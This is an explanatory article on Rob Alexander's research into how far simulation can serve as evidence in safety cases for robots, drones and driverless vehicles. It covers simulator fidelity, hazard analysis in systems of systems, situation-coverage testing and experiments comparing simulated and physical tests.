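# Rob Alexander on simulation as evidence for the safety of autonomous systems

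## Alexander's work and the problem of simulation evidence

Rob Alexander is a computer scientist at the University of York who studies the safety of autonomous systems, which include robots, drones, driverless vehicles and other machines that choose many of their own actions. Developers test these machines heavily in simulation because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a computer can cover far more journeys than a test track can. It is harder to determine how much those runs show about the real machine, and Alexander and his co-authors have studied this question in several ways since the mid-2000s.

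Alexander earned a computer science degree at Keele in 2001 and a doctorate at York, with a 2007 thesis on using simulation for hazard analysis. His own page gives his post as senior lecturer, equivalent to associate professor. The University of York's staff page, *Rob Alexander*, lists his research interests as the safety analysis and testing of autonomous robots, simulation methods for hazard analysis, and the empirical evaluation of safety engineering methods.

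The evaluation work is relevant to simulation because a polished simulation can raise people's confidence in a safety analysis, much as expert opinion does. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that consulting experts, and combining the opinions of several, raises confidence in an analysis, and they ask when expert judgements of risk are valid. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) point out that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases (the documents in which developers argue that a system is safe), although many industries now use them.

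The University of Sheffield's undated profile *Dr Rob Alexander* lists two roles outside his department: leading a working group on autonomous systems within the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and helping to manage the technical side of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The working group's 2018 arguments about road mileage concern the other main source of test evidence besides simulation.

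### From a simulation run to a safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A regulator or independent assessor reads it and decides whether to certify the system. Alexander, the doctor Ruth Alexander-Bown and the York safety researcher Tim Kelly explain how this practice arose in a paper for the *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*, edited by Stepney, Polack and Welch. Older safety standards laid down procedures, such as code reviews, and a developer who followed them could claim to have done enough. They see no particularly strong reason to believe that following a procedure produces a safe system. Newer standards, including the British military's Defence Standard 00-56, set a required level of safety and leave the developer to show that the system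 reaches it. A developer seeking certification therefore needs to know whether simulation counts as evidence.

The simplest safety case addresses each hazard in turn. A hazard is a state of the system that may lead to an accident, such as a car losing its steering. The developers argue that they have found all the hazards and dealt adequately with each, and that the combined risk is tolerable. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly sketch such an argument for an imagined medical product, artificial platelets that doctors would inject to help wounds clot. One of its claims, that the platelets will not harm membranes in the kidney, is supported by evidence from theory, a low-level simulation, animal tests and clinical trials.

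A simulation result can count as evidence in such a position only if the simulator resembles the world in the ways that matter, the runs include the situations that matter, a person or program recognises any failures, and the result bears on the claim in the safety case. Alexander's papers discuss all four conditions, but the arrangement into a chain is this report's own, made to simplify the analysis.

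*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of the real system and its surroundings. *Validity* is whether a simulation result justifies a particular conclusion about the real system. A very detailed simulator can still lead to an invalid conclusion if the conclusion depends on a feature that the simulator lacks. The *reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the same situation in the real world.

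Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) illustrate how this can go wrong with a story in *Situation coverage*. A delivery robot is driving along a fast road on a cold day, watching for ice, when cars ahead of it crash. It calculates that it can leave the road and skid to a halt on the grass just short of a crowd of children, and it adjusts its driving for grass as it leaves the tarmac. But the grass is covered in snow, which nobody had listed as a terrain the robot must handle. The robot locks its wheels and keeps sliding towards the children.

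An ordinary test programme could pass this robot. Testers might exercise every module of its software and check every written requirement without learning how it behaves in snow, because the specification omits snow and no module deals with it.

Suppose the developers had also driven the robot for a million simulated miles. If their simulator treats snow as white grass, with the same grip as grass, the robot stops in time on every run. This error is in a single coefficient of friction, and it can exist even if the graphics are superb. Correcting the friction does not help if no run forces the robot off a cleared road and onto a snowy verge, even when snow covers the rest of the simulated map. The 2015 report's main proposal, a measure called situation coverage, addresses this second problem of which situations the testers run.

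If the robot slides in the snow during a simulation run, something still has to register the slide as a failure. As an example of a detailed requirement, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae offer a rule that within 0.1 seconds of detecting an object that it must not damage and is two seconds from hitting, the robot must send a maximum braking command to each wheel motor. The robot could obey that rule and still slide, and test software that checks only for the braking command would record a pass. They prefer to judge runs against top-level safety requirements, such as never touching a person above a certain speed. The slide then counts as a failure, but only on runs where a person happens to be in the way.

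Finally, suppose a thousand snowy runs end without any contact. They support a claim about snow and verges like those in the simulation, but the safety case concerns a winter of deliveries in a real town, with slush, refrozen ruts and worn tyres. Applying the result to that winter requires reasons to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones, and another thousand runs of the same kind would not provide them.

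### Hunting for hazards in systems of systems

Alexander's first work with simulation, which did not need the whole chain, was on the "system of systems", a collection of semi-independent systems that work together, such as air traffic control or a networked military unit. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) set out the method in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, the first paper in the conference volume *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, edited by Górski.

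In conventional hazard analysis, roughly speaking, an analyst imagines that one component has failed and traces the consequences through a system whose parts and boundary are known. A system of systems changes as aircraft or vehicles join and leave, and wrong information can spread through it by routes nobody planned. Accidents can also result from several small failures at once, or from the actions of two vehicles that would each be safe alone. In their later paper, Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe a reconnaissance aircraft that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on every other unit in the network, the procedures in force, and whether the people involved expect a fight.

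The 2006 method has five steps. The analysts first build a multi-agent simulation, in which each major component, such as an aircraft or a radar station, is a separate software agent with physical capabilities and rules of behaviour. They put most of the detail into how the agents communicate and coordinate, because they expect the surprises there. A model that only reproduces overall performance is not enough, because the analysts cannot simulate the failure of a mechanism that the model leaves out.

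Next they list the ways things could deviate from the plan. They identify each channel through which agents affect one another (a radio link, a network cable, or shared airspace) and apply a set of guide words to it. An interaction might fail to happen, happen unexpectedly, come early or late, involve too much or too little of something, or conflict with another interaction. The guide words come from established techniques for chemical plants and computer systems.

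They then run the simulation with different combinations of deviations, starting with combinations of only a few, because many simultaneous failures are very improbable. This produces more output than anyone can read, so a machine learning algorithm searches the results for rules that connect deviations to accidents. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly chose C4.5, a decision-tree learner that produces a branching series of yes-or-no conditions, partly because people can read the result. They wanted a description short enough for a safety analyst to think about, not a way to predict new runs.

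In the last step, the analyst has to decide whether each rule reflects something that could happen in the real system or is an artefact of the simulation. If it could happen, the analyst looks at how serious the hazard is and what the designers could change.

The authors tried this on an invented military unit fighting guerrillas. Drones fly fixed search paths and add any enemy positions to a picture that all friendly units share. Unmanned guns fire on those positions until the drones report that the enemy is weak enough, and helicopters then carry infantry in. The modellers allowed 18 possible failures of individual units, among them a drone losing its communications or a gun firing off to one side. Each failure could be present or absent, which gives 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 260,000, combinations. The authors ran them all and studied the results by hand, and found three hazards:

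- friendly forces in the field of fire of inaccurate artillery
- a drone in shared airspace with no ability to detect other aircraft
- a helicopter moving within range of a strong enemy unit

They gave the learning algorithm only the first 8,000 runs, reasoning that a larger system could never be searched exhaustively, and checked whether its rules covered the same three hazards.

Some rules were very simple. For example, drones 1 and 4 collided if and only if drone 4 had lost its ability to sense other aircraft. The rule for one of the guns hitting helicopter 1 was stranger. It required that drone 4 had lost communications, drone 2 had not, and gun 3 could still hit the square it aimed at. Watching the runs explained why. Without drone 4's reports, the unit discovers enemy positions in a different order, which changes the order in which the guns fire and the helicopters fly, and a helicopter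 ends up where the shells are landing. If drone 2 also loses communications, the order changes again and the helicopter is safe. One failure is enough to cause this accident, but an analyst working on paper would have had to trace its effects through the whole targeting sequence to find it. Drone 4's route covered an unusually large number of enemy positions, and the paper suggests sharing the coverage more evenly, perhaps with an extra drone.

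The learned rules covered all three hazards, as Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly had predicted, which gives their prediction some support, but not much. They counted a hazard as covered if some rule led to the matching accident, and they left open whether an engineer reading the rules would identify the hazard itself or only notice that the accident could happen. To discard far-fetched rules, they gave every failure a probability of one in a thousand, treated failures as independent, and dropped any rule with a probability below 10<sup>-11</sup>. In effect, this keeps accidents that need up to three failures and drops those that need four or more. They call the approach somewhat naive, since failures in such systems often share a cause.

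The accuracy figures, between 96.7% and 100%, are weaker evidence than they seem. They measure how well the rules fit the runs that produced them, and only 192 of those 8,000 runs ended without any accident. The analysis compared the runs containing each type of accident with the safe runs and left out the rest, so the rule about the guns and helicopter 1 rests on 14 accidents and, it appears, those 192 safe runs. Classifying all of these runs as safe would be right 93% of the time. For enemy fire hitting helicopter 1, the learned rules scored 96.7%, but by the same calculation, always predicting an accident would have scored about 97%.

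### Finding hazards and showing that few remain

These problems do not invalidate the method for its intended purpose. Two years later, Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly stressed that the work was for identifying and analysing hazards and did not attempt "confirmatory safety analysis". They considered the simulation useful if it found a single hazard that other techniques missed, even if it also produced several unrealistic ones. An analyst can check each candidate against the real system and discard the false ones, limited only by the effort this takes. By then, the researchers had tried the approach on two case studies, one invented and one supplied by industry, and they still wanted to see it repeated on a real development project.

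Whoever writes a safety case, by contrast, has to argue that no serious hazard remains. A missed hazard makes that argument wrong, whereas in a search for hazards it only leaves the analyst no better off. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly distinguish two ways to miss a hazard. The analysis may fail to reveal one that is in the model, or the model may leave out one that exists in reality.

The military example illustrates the difference, although Alexander and his co-authors did not use it for this purpose in the 2006 paper. They listed five types of accident that their model allowed, including a helicopter colliding with another helicopter and a helicopter colliding with a drone. They ran every combination of failures they had defined, and neither collision happened. The search was complete for those failures in that scenario. It did not show that helicopters in a real unit cannot collide,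 because the modellers had put in only failures of individual units, and those failures happened not to bring any helicopters together.

In the 2008 paper, Alexander and his co-authors warn that a detailed simulation, especially one with attractive animation, may persuade engineers that no hazards exist because none appeared. They doubt that observation alone could ever justify such confidence, and think it has to rest on a theory of when a hazard analysis is complete enough to believe. They write that anyone who wants to use simulation in direct support of a safety argument "must aim higher" than their own method did, particularly in establishing that the results deserve confidence.

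## Whether the simulator is close enough to reality

Every simulator leaves things out. Whether an omission matters depends on what the developers want to conclude, so the same simulator can support one claim but not another. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly take roughly this view in the 2008 workshop volume edited by Stepney and colleagues. They write that a safety case needs evidence that the developers can predict the key properties that bear on the safety requirements, and that those properties will have suitable values. It does not need an accurate model of the whole system. Developers can leave out anything else, though they may have to argue that it is irrelevant. They can also reduce the work by forbidding use of the system where they cannot predict it.

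Their example is respiration, the chain of chemical reactions by which cells release energy. Someone simulating a military unit needs to know, at most, that a pilot with low blood sugar is less alert. Someone designing artificial platelets may need to simulate the chemistry itself, because the platelets might attract and accumulate one of the by-products.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.7 Using simulation*, part of York's guidance for developers, applies the same idea to robots. Under this guidance, a simulation for testing a vehicle's sensing needs realistic raw sensor data and an accurate model of how the environment affects it, but no detailed model of how the vehicle moves. For the delivery robot that skidded on a snowy verge, testers would need realistic pictures of snow to check whether its camera can tell snow from grass. To check whether it stops in time, they would need the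 right friction, but they could do without pictures if they told the robot what it was driving on.

The direction of a simulator's error matters as well as its size. An engineer can check a false alarm against the real system and discard it, but if the simulator cannot produce an accident, there is nothing to check, and more runs will not reveal it. This could happen with the platelets. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly point out that the immune system learns, so a patient's first injection might do no visible harm and the second might do severe harm. They conclude that any simulation addressing such hazards needs a reasonable immune system model. If the modellers gave the simulated immune system fixed responses, every second injection would go exactly like the first, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

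To show that a hazard is absent, a developer therefore has to know every mechanism that could plausibly cause it and include them all in the simulation. The 2008 paper suggests this is difficult even for large and familiar machines. Engineers know a vehicle's weight and maximum engine output, but much less about its mechanical tolerances, its software faults or its condition after years of use and repair. The paper cites the 1974 crash of a DC-10 airliner, caused by a cargo door that was hard to shut. A simulation in which the door is always either open or properly shut could not have reproduced that crash.

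### A collision between two timesteps

Sometimes modellers include the right mechanism, but the simulation still misses the hazard because of a technical setting. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy has a companion page, under the same title, on collaborative robots, which work alongside people in factories. The page is credited only to a project, the CSI:Cobot demonstrator, and follows a method that Alexander developed with Lesage. In its example, a robot takes parts from an operator and holds them in an automatic welder so that the operator can stay clear. One hazard is an operator standing too close while the welder is on.

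Many simulators advance in fixed timesteps, and according to the guidance, a large step may miss short events such as collisions. Suppose, for example, that an operator reaches across the robot's path, and the hand and the gripper occupy the same space for 0.1 seconds, but the simulator updates positions and checks for contact only every 0.5 seconds. If the timing of the reach varies at random, an update will coincide with about one collision in five. In the other four, the hand passes through the gripper and the software records a safe run. The problem is worse if the operator and robot always start on an update and move at the same speeds. The contact then falls in the same gap between updates every time, so a thousand runs can all miss it.

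Cutting the step to 0.05 seconds would catch every collision of this length, but it needs ten times as many updates. Monitoring a zone wider than the contact itself would take less computation. The guidance recommends monitors that overestimate danger, and gives the example of a rule that flags any operator less than one metre from a welder that is switched on. This rule raises a false alarm when the operator is safely behind a barrier, but an engineer can recognise and dismiss it. Applied to the gripper, a one-metre rule would easily catch the reaching hand, because at a relative speed of one metre per second, a hand on a direct path stays inside the zone for two seconds, or about four updates. The wider rule does not help with timing, though. The 2015 report's sample requirement is that a robot sends a braking command within 0.1 seconds, which nobody can test with half-second steps.

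Developers can sometimes avoid modelling a difficult mechanism. For example, an oily part might slip from a robot's gripper, and simulating how it slips would take complicated physics. The guidance suggests making the gripper drop parts at random instead, and checking that the robot never moves in a way that would turn a dropped part into a fast projectile. This tests the consequences of a slip but doesn't measure how often parts slip, so if the safety case needs that figure, the developers have to get it elsewhere.

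The same technique might have helped with the snow. Developers who had never thought of snow could still have made the simulated ground suddenly slippery at random times and seen what happened when the robot steered towards a crowd and relied on its brakes.

### Writing the argument down

If fidelity depends on purpose, someone has to state the purpose and defend the omissions. Alexander worked on this with colleagues from CoSMoS, a project at York and Kent on simulating complex systems. In a 2009 poster, Polack, Andrews and colleagues, in *Arguing the Validity of Models and Simulations for Scientific Exploration*, with Ghetiu and Alexander as the other two authors, hold that nobody can have absolute assurance that a simulation of a complex system is valid. People can only ask whether it is good enough for their purpose. The poster breaks this into smaller questions:

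- Does the model represent reality well enough?
- Does the program represent its design well enough?
- Does the large-scale behaviour that emerges in the simulation correspond to what emerges in reality?
- Are the scale and scope sufficient?

The authors were writing about scientific simulation, mainly in biology, but they took their method from safety certification. The modellers record their assumptions, simplifications and design decisions, then present their case as a diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence.

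Ghetiu, Alexander and colleagues (2009) wanted to extend an existing simulation of how plants of one species vary. This meant rebuilding it, so they had to show that the new version was adequately equivalent to the old one. As Polack and colleagues summarise it, the argument starts by defining "adequately equivalent" and describing both models. Three claims follow: that both models represent the same science, that the new program's simplifications are adequately equivalent to the old one's, and that the two give the same results. The claim about results has two parts: the simulations should agree at the edges of the range of inputs over which the old one is valid, and on the experiments that scientists originally used to validate it. Ghetiu and colleagues also leave a place for someone to justify why those experiments are a good test.

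This is a useful discipline, but one weakness as a basis for a safety claim is that it relies on the judgment of people who may all have overlooked the same thing. The new plant simulation had to satisfy the scientist responsible for the old one. According to the poster, an argument in certification is also valid if the certifiers accept it, as long as its premises are not obviously false or inconsistent and do not allow an obviously false conclusion.

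The second weakness is that a simulation equivalent to an older one shares its omissions. Ghetiu and colleagues do say they want similar arguments that a model represents some perspective on reality. For a vehicle, that would mean comparing the simulator with physical tests, including tests at the edges of the range. The tests at the edges are often the dangerous ones that the developers wanted to avoid by using a simulator.

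The main benefit is probably that a specific claim is easier to challenge. Ghetiu, Polack and Bown (2010), writing without Alexander, note that critics distrust simulation research because the software can hide errors or flawed designs that bias the results. Their poster on the same plant work adds that vague claims are hard to invalidate. A reviewer who reads "Grip on every verge is within 10% of the grip we measured on dry grass" will think to ask about rain, and perhaps snow, but would find little to question in "The simulator is realistic". The list will still omit any assumption that nobody has noticed, and one plant study cannot show how many errors the method would catch in practice.

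Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly used a lighter method in their own hazard analysis. They listed the failures and accidents that the model had to cover, and checked the list at each stage between the written description and the running program. This guards against omitting a hazard along the way. They add that even a perfect translation of the description into a program would not have shown that the simulation matched the real world.

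### One car tested four ways

Researchers in Munich, working independently of Alexander, have measured errors in both directions on a single vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car round indoor tracks and compared four kinds of test:

- software only, with the car, its sensors and the room all simulated
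- vehicle-in-the-loop, in which a real car moves across a real floor but its driving software receives simulated sensor data
- mixed reality, in which the real car uses its real sensors and the simulator inserts virtual objects into what they record
- a fully physical test

They used two driving systems. One was a neural network that steers directly from camera images, trained on 50 laps of real driving in the first room. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path round them and follows it. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. On an easy course, neither system failed in any kind of test. The researchers then put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and later moved to a second room with a different floor, different lane markings and a background that wasn't in the network's training images.

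| Driving system and course | Software only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, harder course | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder course | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, second room | 0 of 3 failed | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, second room | 0 of 3 failed | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

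The software-only simulator underestimated the network's performance on the harder course and overestimated it in the second room. It also overestimated the modular system's performance on the harder course. A single fidelity score for this simulator would therefore mean very little. The two kinds of error also have different practical consequences. A developer who saw the network fail five times out of five could put the real car on the track and find that it drove the course without trouble. But if the modular system passed eight times out of eight, the developer would have no particular reason to look further.

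The second row alone is only suggestive, because the numbers are small. If four failures fell at random among sixteen runs, all four would land in the same group of eight about 8% of the time. In a further experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the modular system's obstacle detection and gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one. This strengthens the evidence and suggests that the real failures came from the depth sensing, a problem that didn't appear in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data.

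The simulated car's movements were also wrong, some of them badly. When the researchers replayed the same commands to both cars, the simulated one travelled about 30% too far. They also report that its average speed was far too low, which is hard to reconcile with the extra distance, since each run lasted three seconds. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only about 14% too small on right turns. The researchers suspect it was calibrated on right turns.

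Yet once the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths on the harder course stayed within about 0.25 metres of each other. This is probably because the modular system keeps checking its position and steering back towards its planned path, so errors in the simulated steering do not build up. Despite its poor physics, the simulator was close enough to reality to test the planner on this course, but not to test obstacle detection, and simulating the tyres and steering more accurately would not have changed that.

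Mixed reality matched the physical tests best. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, its camera images of obstacles scored 0.93, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated ones. Some of this success is built into the methods, since a mixed-reality image is mostly a real photograph and a vehicle-in-the-loop test moves a real car. The more informative result is that vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which had almost no error in the car's movement, still failed the network all five times on a course the network could drive.

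The researchers acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and that the car and tracks were simple, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators, though of a different size. They also suggest using the two hybrid methods to replay critical or failing cases found in software-only simulation. That would expose false alarms like the network's five failures, but it would miss false passes like the modular system's eight unless somebody also replayed some of the passing cases.

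### One simulation of every vehicle

The Munich car had the track to itself, but a simulator of a public road also has to reproduce other companies' software. In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, written for the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) consider cars from competing manufacturers that are each safe when judged alone but dangerous in combination. They compare this to the sudden market crashes that simple trading programs have caused by reacting to one another, and they list it as a problem that nobody has shown to be solvable.

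They write that one possible answer is for a central authority to maintain a detailed simulation of all the autonomous systems in use, but they see several difficulties. One is that the authority would have to show that the simulation was close enough to reality, which is very demanding for this purpose. A test of one car's brakes can treat the other cars as simple moving obstacles, but this simulation would have to reproduce their decisions, because those decisions are the possible source of danger. The authority would therefore need each manufacturer's driving software or a very good copy of it.

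The authority would also have to keep up with software updates. If 20 manufacturers each had three versions on the road, there would be 60 versions and 1,770 possible pairs, and replacing one version would mean testing 59 pairs again. When two cars conflict, somebody has to decide which manufacturer must change its design. Alexander and colleagues worry about giving an unfair advantage to whoever reached the market first, which would happen if the newcomer always had to adapt.

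Finally, the authority would have to choose how many simulations to run and what properties they should have. Millions of runs of ordinary traffic might reveal little if the danger arises only when three particular cars meet at an icy junction.

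## Which situations to simulate, and how to reach the rare ones

A simulator that models the friction of snow correctly helps only if some run sends the robot onto snow. Testers usually judge their choice of runs with a coverage measure, which records how much of a given list the tests have exercised. In their 2015 report, Alexander and colleagues argue that tests can cover all the code, all the requirements or a whole set of scenarios and still miss a dangerous situation.

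*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. As with the snowy verge, tests of the code and the written requirements can miss this situation if nobody thought of it. A scenario might include a wide lorry, but scenarios in this sense are fixed sequences of events. Suppose the script sends an oncoming car past ten seconds into the run. If the car under test hesitates and pulls out after twelve seconds, the road is clear, and the run doesn't test what the car does when it meets traffic halfway past the lorry.

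Alexander and colleagues propose counting situations instead. A *situation* is a starting state plus the rules for how it unfolds, so what happens next depends partly on what the car does. *Situation coverage* is the share of a defined set of possible situations that the tests have exercised. They do not suggest relying on this measure alone.

A tester who writes tests one at a time may forget the same things the programmers did. They also hope to reduce this risk by having testers list the ingredients of situations, such as surfaces, weather and road users, and letting a computer combine them. Because this is a less direct way to write tests, testers should be less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes. This seems reasonable, but the computer can only combine what somebody listed. If the list of surfaces omits snow, the tests can reach 100% coverage without any snow.

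### Fifteen junctions and sixty boxes

The 2015 report works through an example with a simulated car in a road network. The number of possible maps is practically infinite, so the authors simplify by letting roads leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west. Each arm is either present or absent, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations, or 15 without the one that has no roads. The 15 shapes are four dead ends, six shapes with two arms, four T-junctions and a crossroads.

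The paper then adds four types of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. Testers could require the car to visit every shape and meet every type, which makes 15 + 4 = 19 requirements, but the car might then meet bicycles only at crossroads. Requiring it to meet every type at every shape gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations.

Two imagined faults show what these boxes might contain. In the first, the car ignores the length and turning circle of lorries. A lorry arrives from the north and turns left just as the car, arriving from the east, turns right. The lorry takes longer to clear the junction than the car expects, and its back wheels swing out. In the second, the car assumes that all vehicles accelerate alike, and it commits to a turn before a slow bicycle has got out of the way.

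The report acknowledges that testers could tick all 60 boxes and find neither fault, because the boxes don't specify directions, speeds or timing. Two vehicles that reach a T-junction by different arms can enter and leave it in 24 ways. Suppose the lorry fault appears in only one of them, and only when the gap between the arrivals falls within a particular tenth of its range. If all the possibilities are equally likely, each run has a 1 in 240 chance of revealing the fault. The report suggests that testers might hit each box ten times with different runs, but ten runs would have only about a 4% chance of finding this fault. Adding directions to the criterion would help, but it would turn one box into 24, and every further detail would multiply the number again.

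Testers also have to decide when a situation counts as covered. *Ahead-of-run* coverage depends on what is in the simulated world at the start. If the map contains a lorry and a T-junction, that combination counts as covered even if the lorry never comes near the car. *In-run* coverage depends on what happens during the run, so the combination counts only if the car meets a lorry at a T-junction. The report suggests defining a meeting as a situation in which the car must act to avoid breaking a traffic rule.

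In-run coverage is more informative but harder to use. Testers need software that recognises a meeting, and it is difficult to design a starting state that is sure to lead to one, so they may have to generate many candidates and search among them. The difference matters even more for simulators built on generative AI, which may not produce the situation the tester requested. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, requested 360 runs from one such simulator, which produced the requested situation in full in 304 and only in part in 56. A coverage figure based on the requests would have counted all 360 as fully covered.

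### Treating different situations as the same

Each box groups many situations as equivalent. This relies on the *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that a system will behave, or at least fail, in the same way in all of them. The lorry fault breaks this assumption, because two runs in the same box can have opposite results. A safe run is evidence about the rest of its box only to the extent that the hypothesis is true there.

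Alexander and colleagues therefore want a theory behind any coverage measure that supports a safety argument, and they offer three possible grounds for one:

- past experience of which objects and combinations have caused trouble for similar systems
- an abstract model of how a robot works, with situations counted as equivalent if they have the same significance for the model
- a systematic breakdown of the environment, from very general categories to concrete ones

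The report stresses that autonomous robots resemble neither humans nor traditional software, so past experience is probably weakest where developers need it most. A thorough breakdown of the environment can still omit a distinction that matters only to the machine, such as whether a lorry trailer looks like the sky to its camera. An abstract model could capture such distinctions, but only if the real software works like the model, which would be hard to show for a neural network trained on images.

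Current driving software makes the hypothesis harder to defend. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two common assumptions in testing. One is that a car following another at a safe distance will behave the same if testers add vehicles in other lanes that are irrelevant to its decision. The other is that a car that passes a demanding test will also pass an easier version of it. AI driving agents do not reliably behave in either of these ways in simulation.

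If the hypothesis is doubtful, testers need many varied runs in each box, and they have no agreed way to decide when to stop. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners described ways to add scenarios but no established method for deciding when coverage was sufficient.

### Reaching rare situations

Alexander and colleagues agree that the situations missed by a random generator with realistic frequencies would tend to be improbable, but they do not think testers can safely ignore them.

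Every generator is biased. Some situations appear only after an unlikely series of random choices, however common they are on real roads. The generator that Hawkins and Alexander later wrote tries only a limited number of times to place each object, and leaves the object out if it finds no room. It therefore tends to produce too few crowded maps, although crowded streets are common in towns.

The frequencies are also estimates. Alexander and colleagues suggest that with a target of 10<sup>-6</sup>, testers might need to estimate a situation's frequency at 10<sup>-8</sup> before they could confidently ignore it. They give no units, but if the figures are per journey and testers may underestimate a frequency by up to a hundredfold, a situation estimated at 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> could really occur at 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. With a cut-off of 10<sup>-6</sup>, testers would leave it out, expecting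 a fleet that makes a million journeys a day to meet it once every two days, when the fleet could actually meet it 50 times a day. With a cut-off of 10<sup>-8</sup>, every situation they leave out would have a true frequency below 10<sup>-6</sup>, unless they had underestimated it by more than a hundredfold.

Even the stricter cut-off applies to each situation separately, so it does not limit how often the omitted situations occur in total. If testers leave out 10,000 situations that each occur once in ten million journeys, about one journey in a thousand will include one of them.

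Detailed simulation is also slow. A random generator that follows the estimated frequencies needs 100 million runs, on average, to produce one example of a situation with a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup> per run. At ten seconds a run, this would take one computer about 32 years, or a thousand computers 12 days. A fault that also depends on timing might take hundreds of examples to reveal. A coverage-guided generator can save much of this time by checking each candidate before running it and discarding those that belong to types of situation it has already covered.

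Combining detailed simulation with a faster, less detailed kind also helps. *SimFusion* (2026) reports a method that needed up to 31.4% fewer detailed runs than detailed simulation alone and found failures up to three times faster. In two case studies with the driving software Autoware, it covered 94% and 100% of the failure types the researchers were counting, compared with 60% and 83% for detailed simulation alone and 23% and 0% for the less detailed kind alone. These gains are useful, but too small to make random testing practical for situations as rare as 10<sup>-8</sup>.

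Testers could also search for difficult situations, for example by favouring routes with many junctions. Alexander and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance everything that will be difficult for a new system, so they want variety. Proma and Alexander (2023) argue in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* that a search guided by the safety problems already found gives little basis for stating in a safety case how thorough the testing was.

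Fixing many very rare faults may improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. They add that even complete coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which situations the testers ran, not how often the vehicle will fail in use.

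### Testing the idea with seeded faults

The 2015 report predicted that experiments would show situation coverage to be a cost-effective way of finding faults. Few people had checked this when Tahir and Alexander (2020) reviewed work published up to August 2019. Their review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, found 26 relevant papers, of which six used situation coverage. Twenty-three of the 26 relied on simulation alone, and the reviewers rated the papers relatively low for rigour of evaluation. Their division of the field into scenario, situation and requirements coverage is still in use, for example in *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025).

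Hawkins and Alexander ran this group's first direct comparison. Their simulated car had to reach a target in a small road network without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing the centre line without good reason. They defined situations by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. They divided each distance into six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells, like the boxes in the earlier example. They chose these distances mostly for ease of implementation.

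They then wrote 20 seeded faults, defects added on purpose to see whether a test method finds them, and used seven that were relatively easy to trigger. One halved the range at which the car looked for road markings. Another made it look for obstacles only straight ahead while overtaking.

The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 candidate maps at random and simulated a map only if it fell in an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. Both methods ran each simulated map seven times, once with each fault, and the researchers repeated the comparison five times.

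| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Situation coverage | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Hawkins and Alexander conclude that the guided method had no significant benefit for this car and these faults. They suggest this was because the faults were so easy to find that random testing had already done very well, and because the car was immature. About a third of runs included an accident even when the car had no seeded fault. If a seeded fault's code ran harmlessly and the car then crashed for some other reason, the software still recorded the fault as found.

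This weakens the main results considerably. Across 170 or more maps, the software would have recorded even a harmless fault as found many times, as long as the faulty code ran, so a score of seven out of seven is very weak evidence that the tests detected the faults. Many of the maps that "revealed" all seven faults may have been ones where the car would have crashed without them.

The small advantage per map may not come from variety either. The guided method favoured longer routes because it had to fill the cells for distant targets, and a longer drive gives any fault more time to cause trouble. Its lead was 16 percentage points for the two faults that appear only during overtaking, which is more likely on a long route, and between 3 and 6 points for the other five. The longer routes also took longer to simulate. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults detected per map gives about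 860 detections for the guided method and 980 for random testing in the same time.

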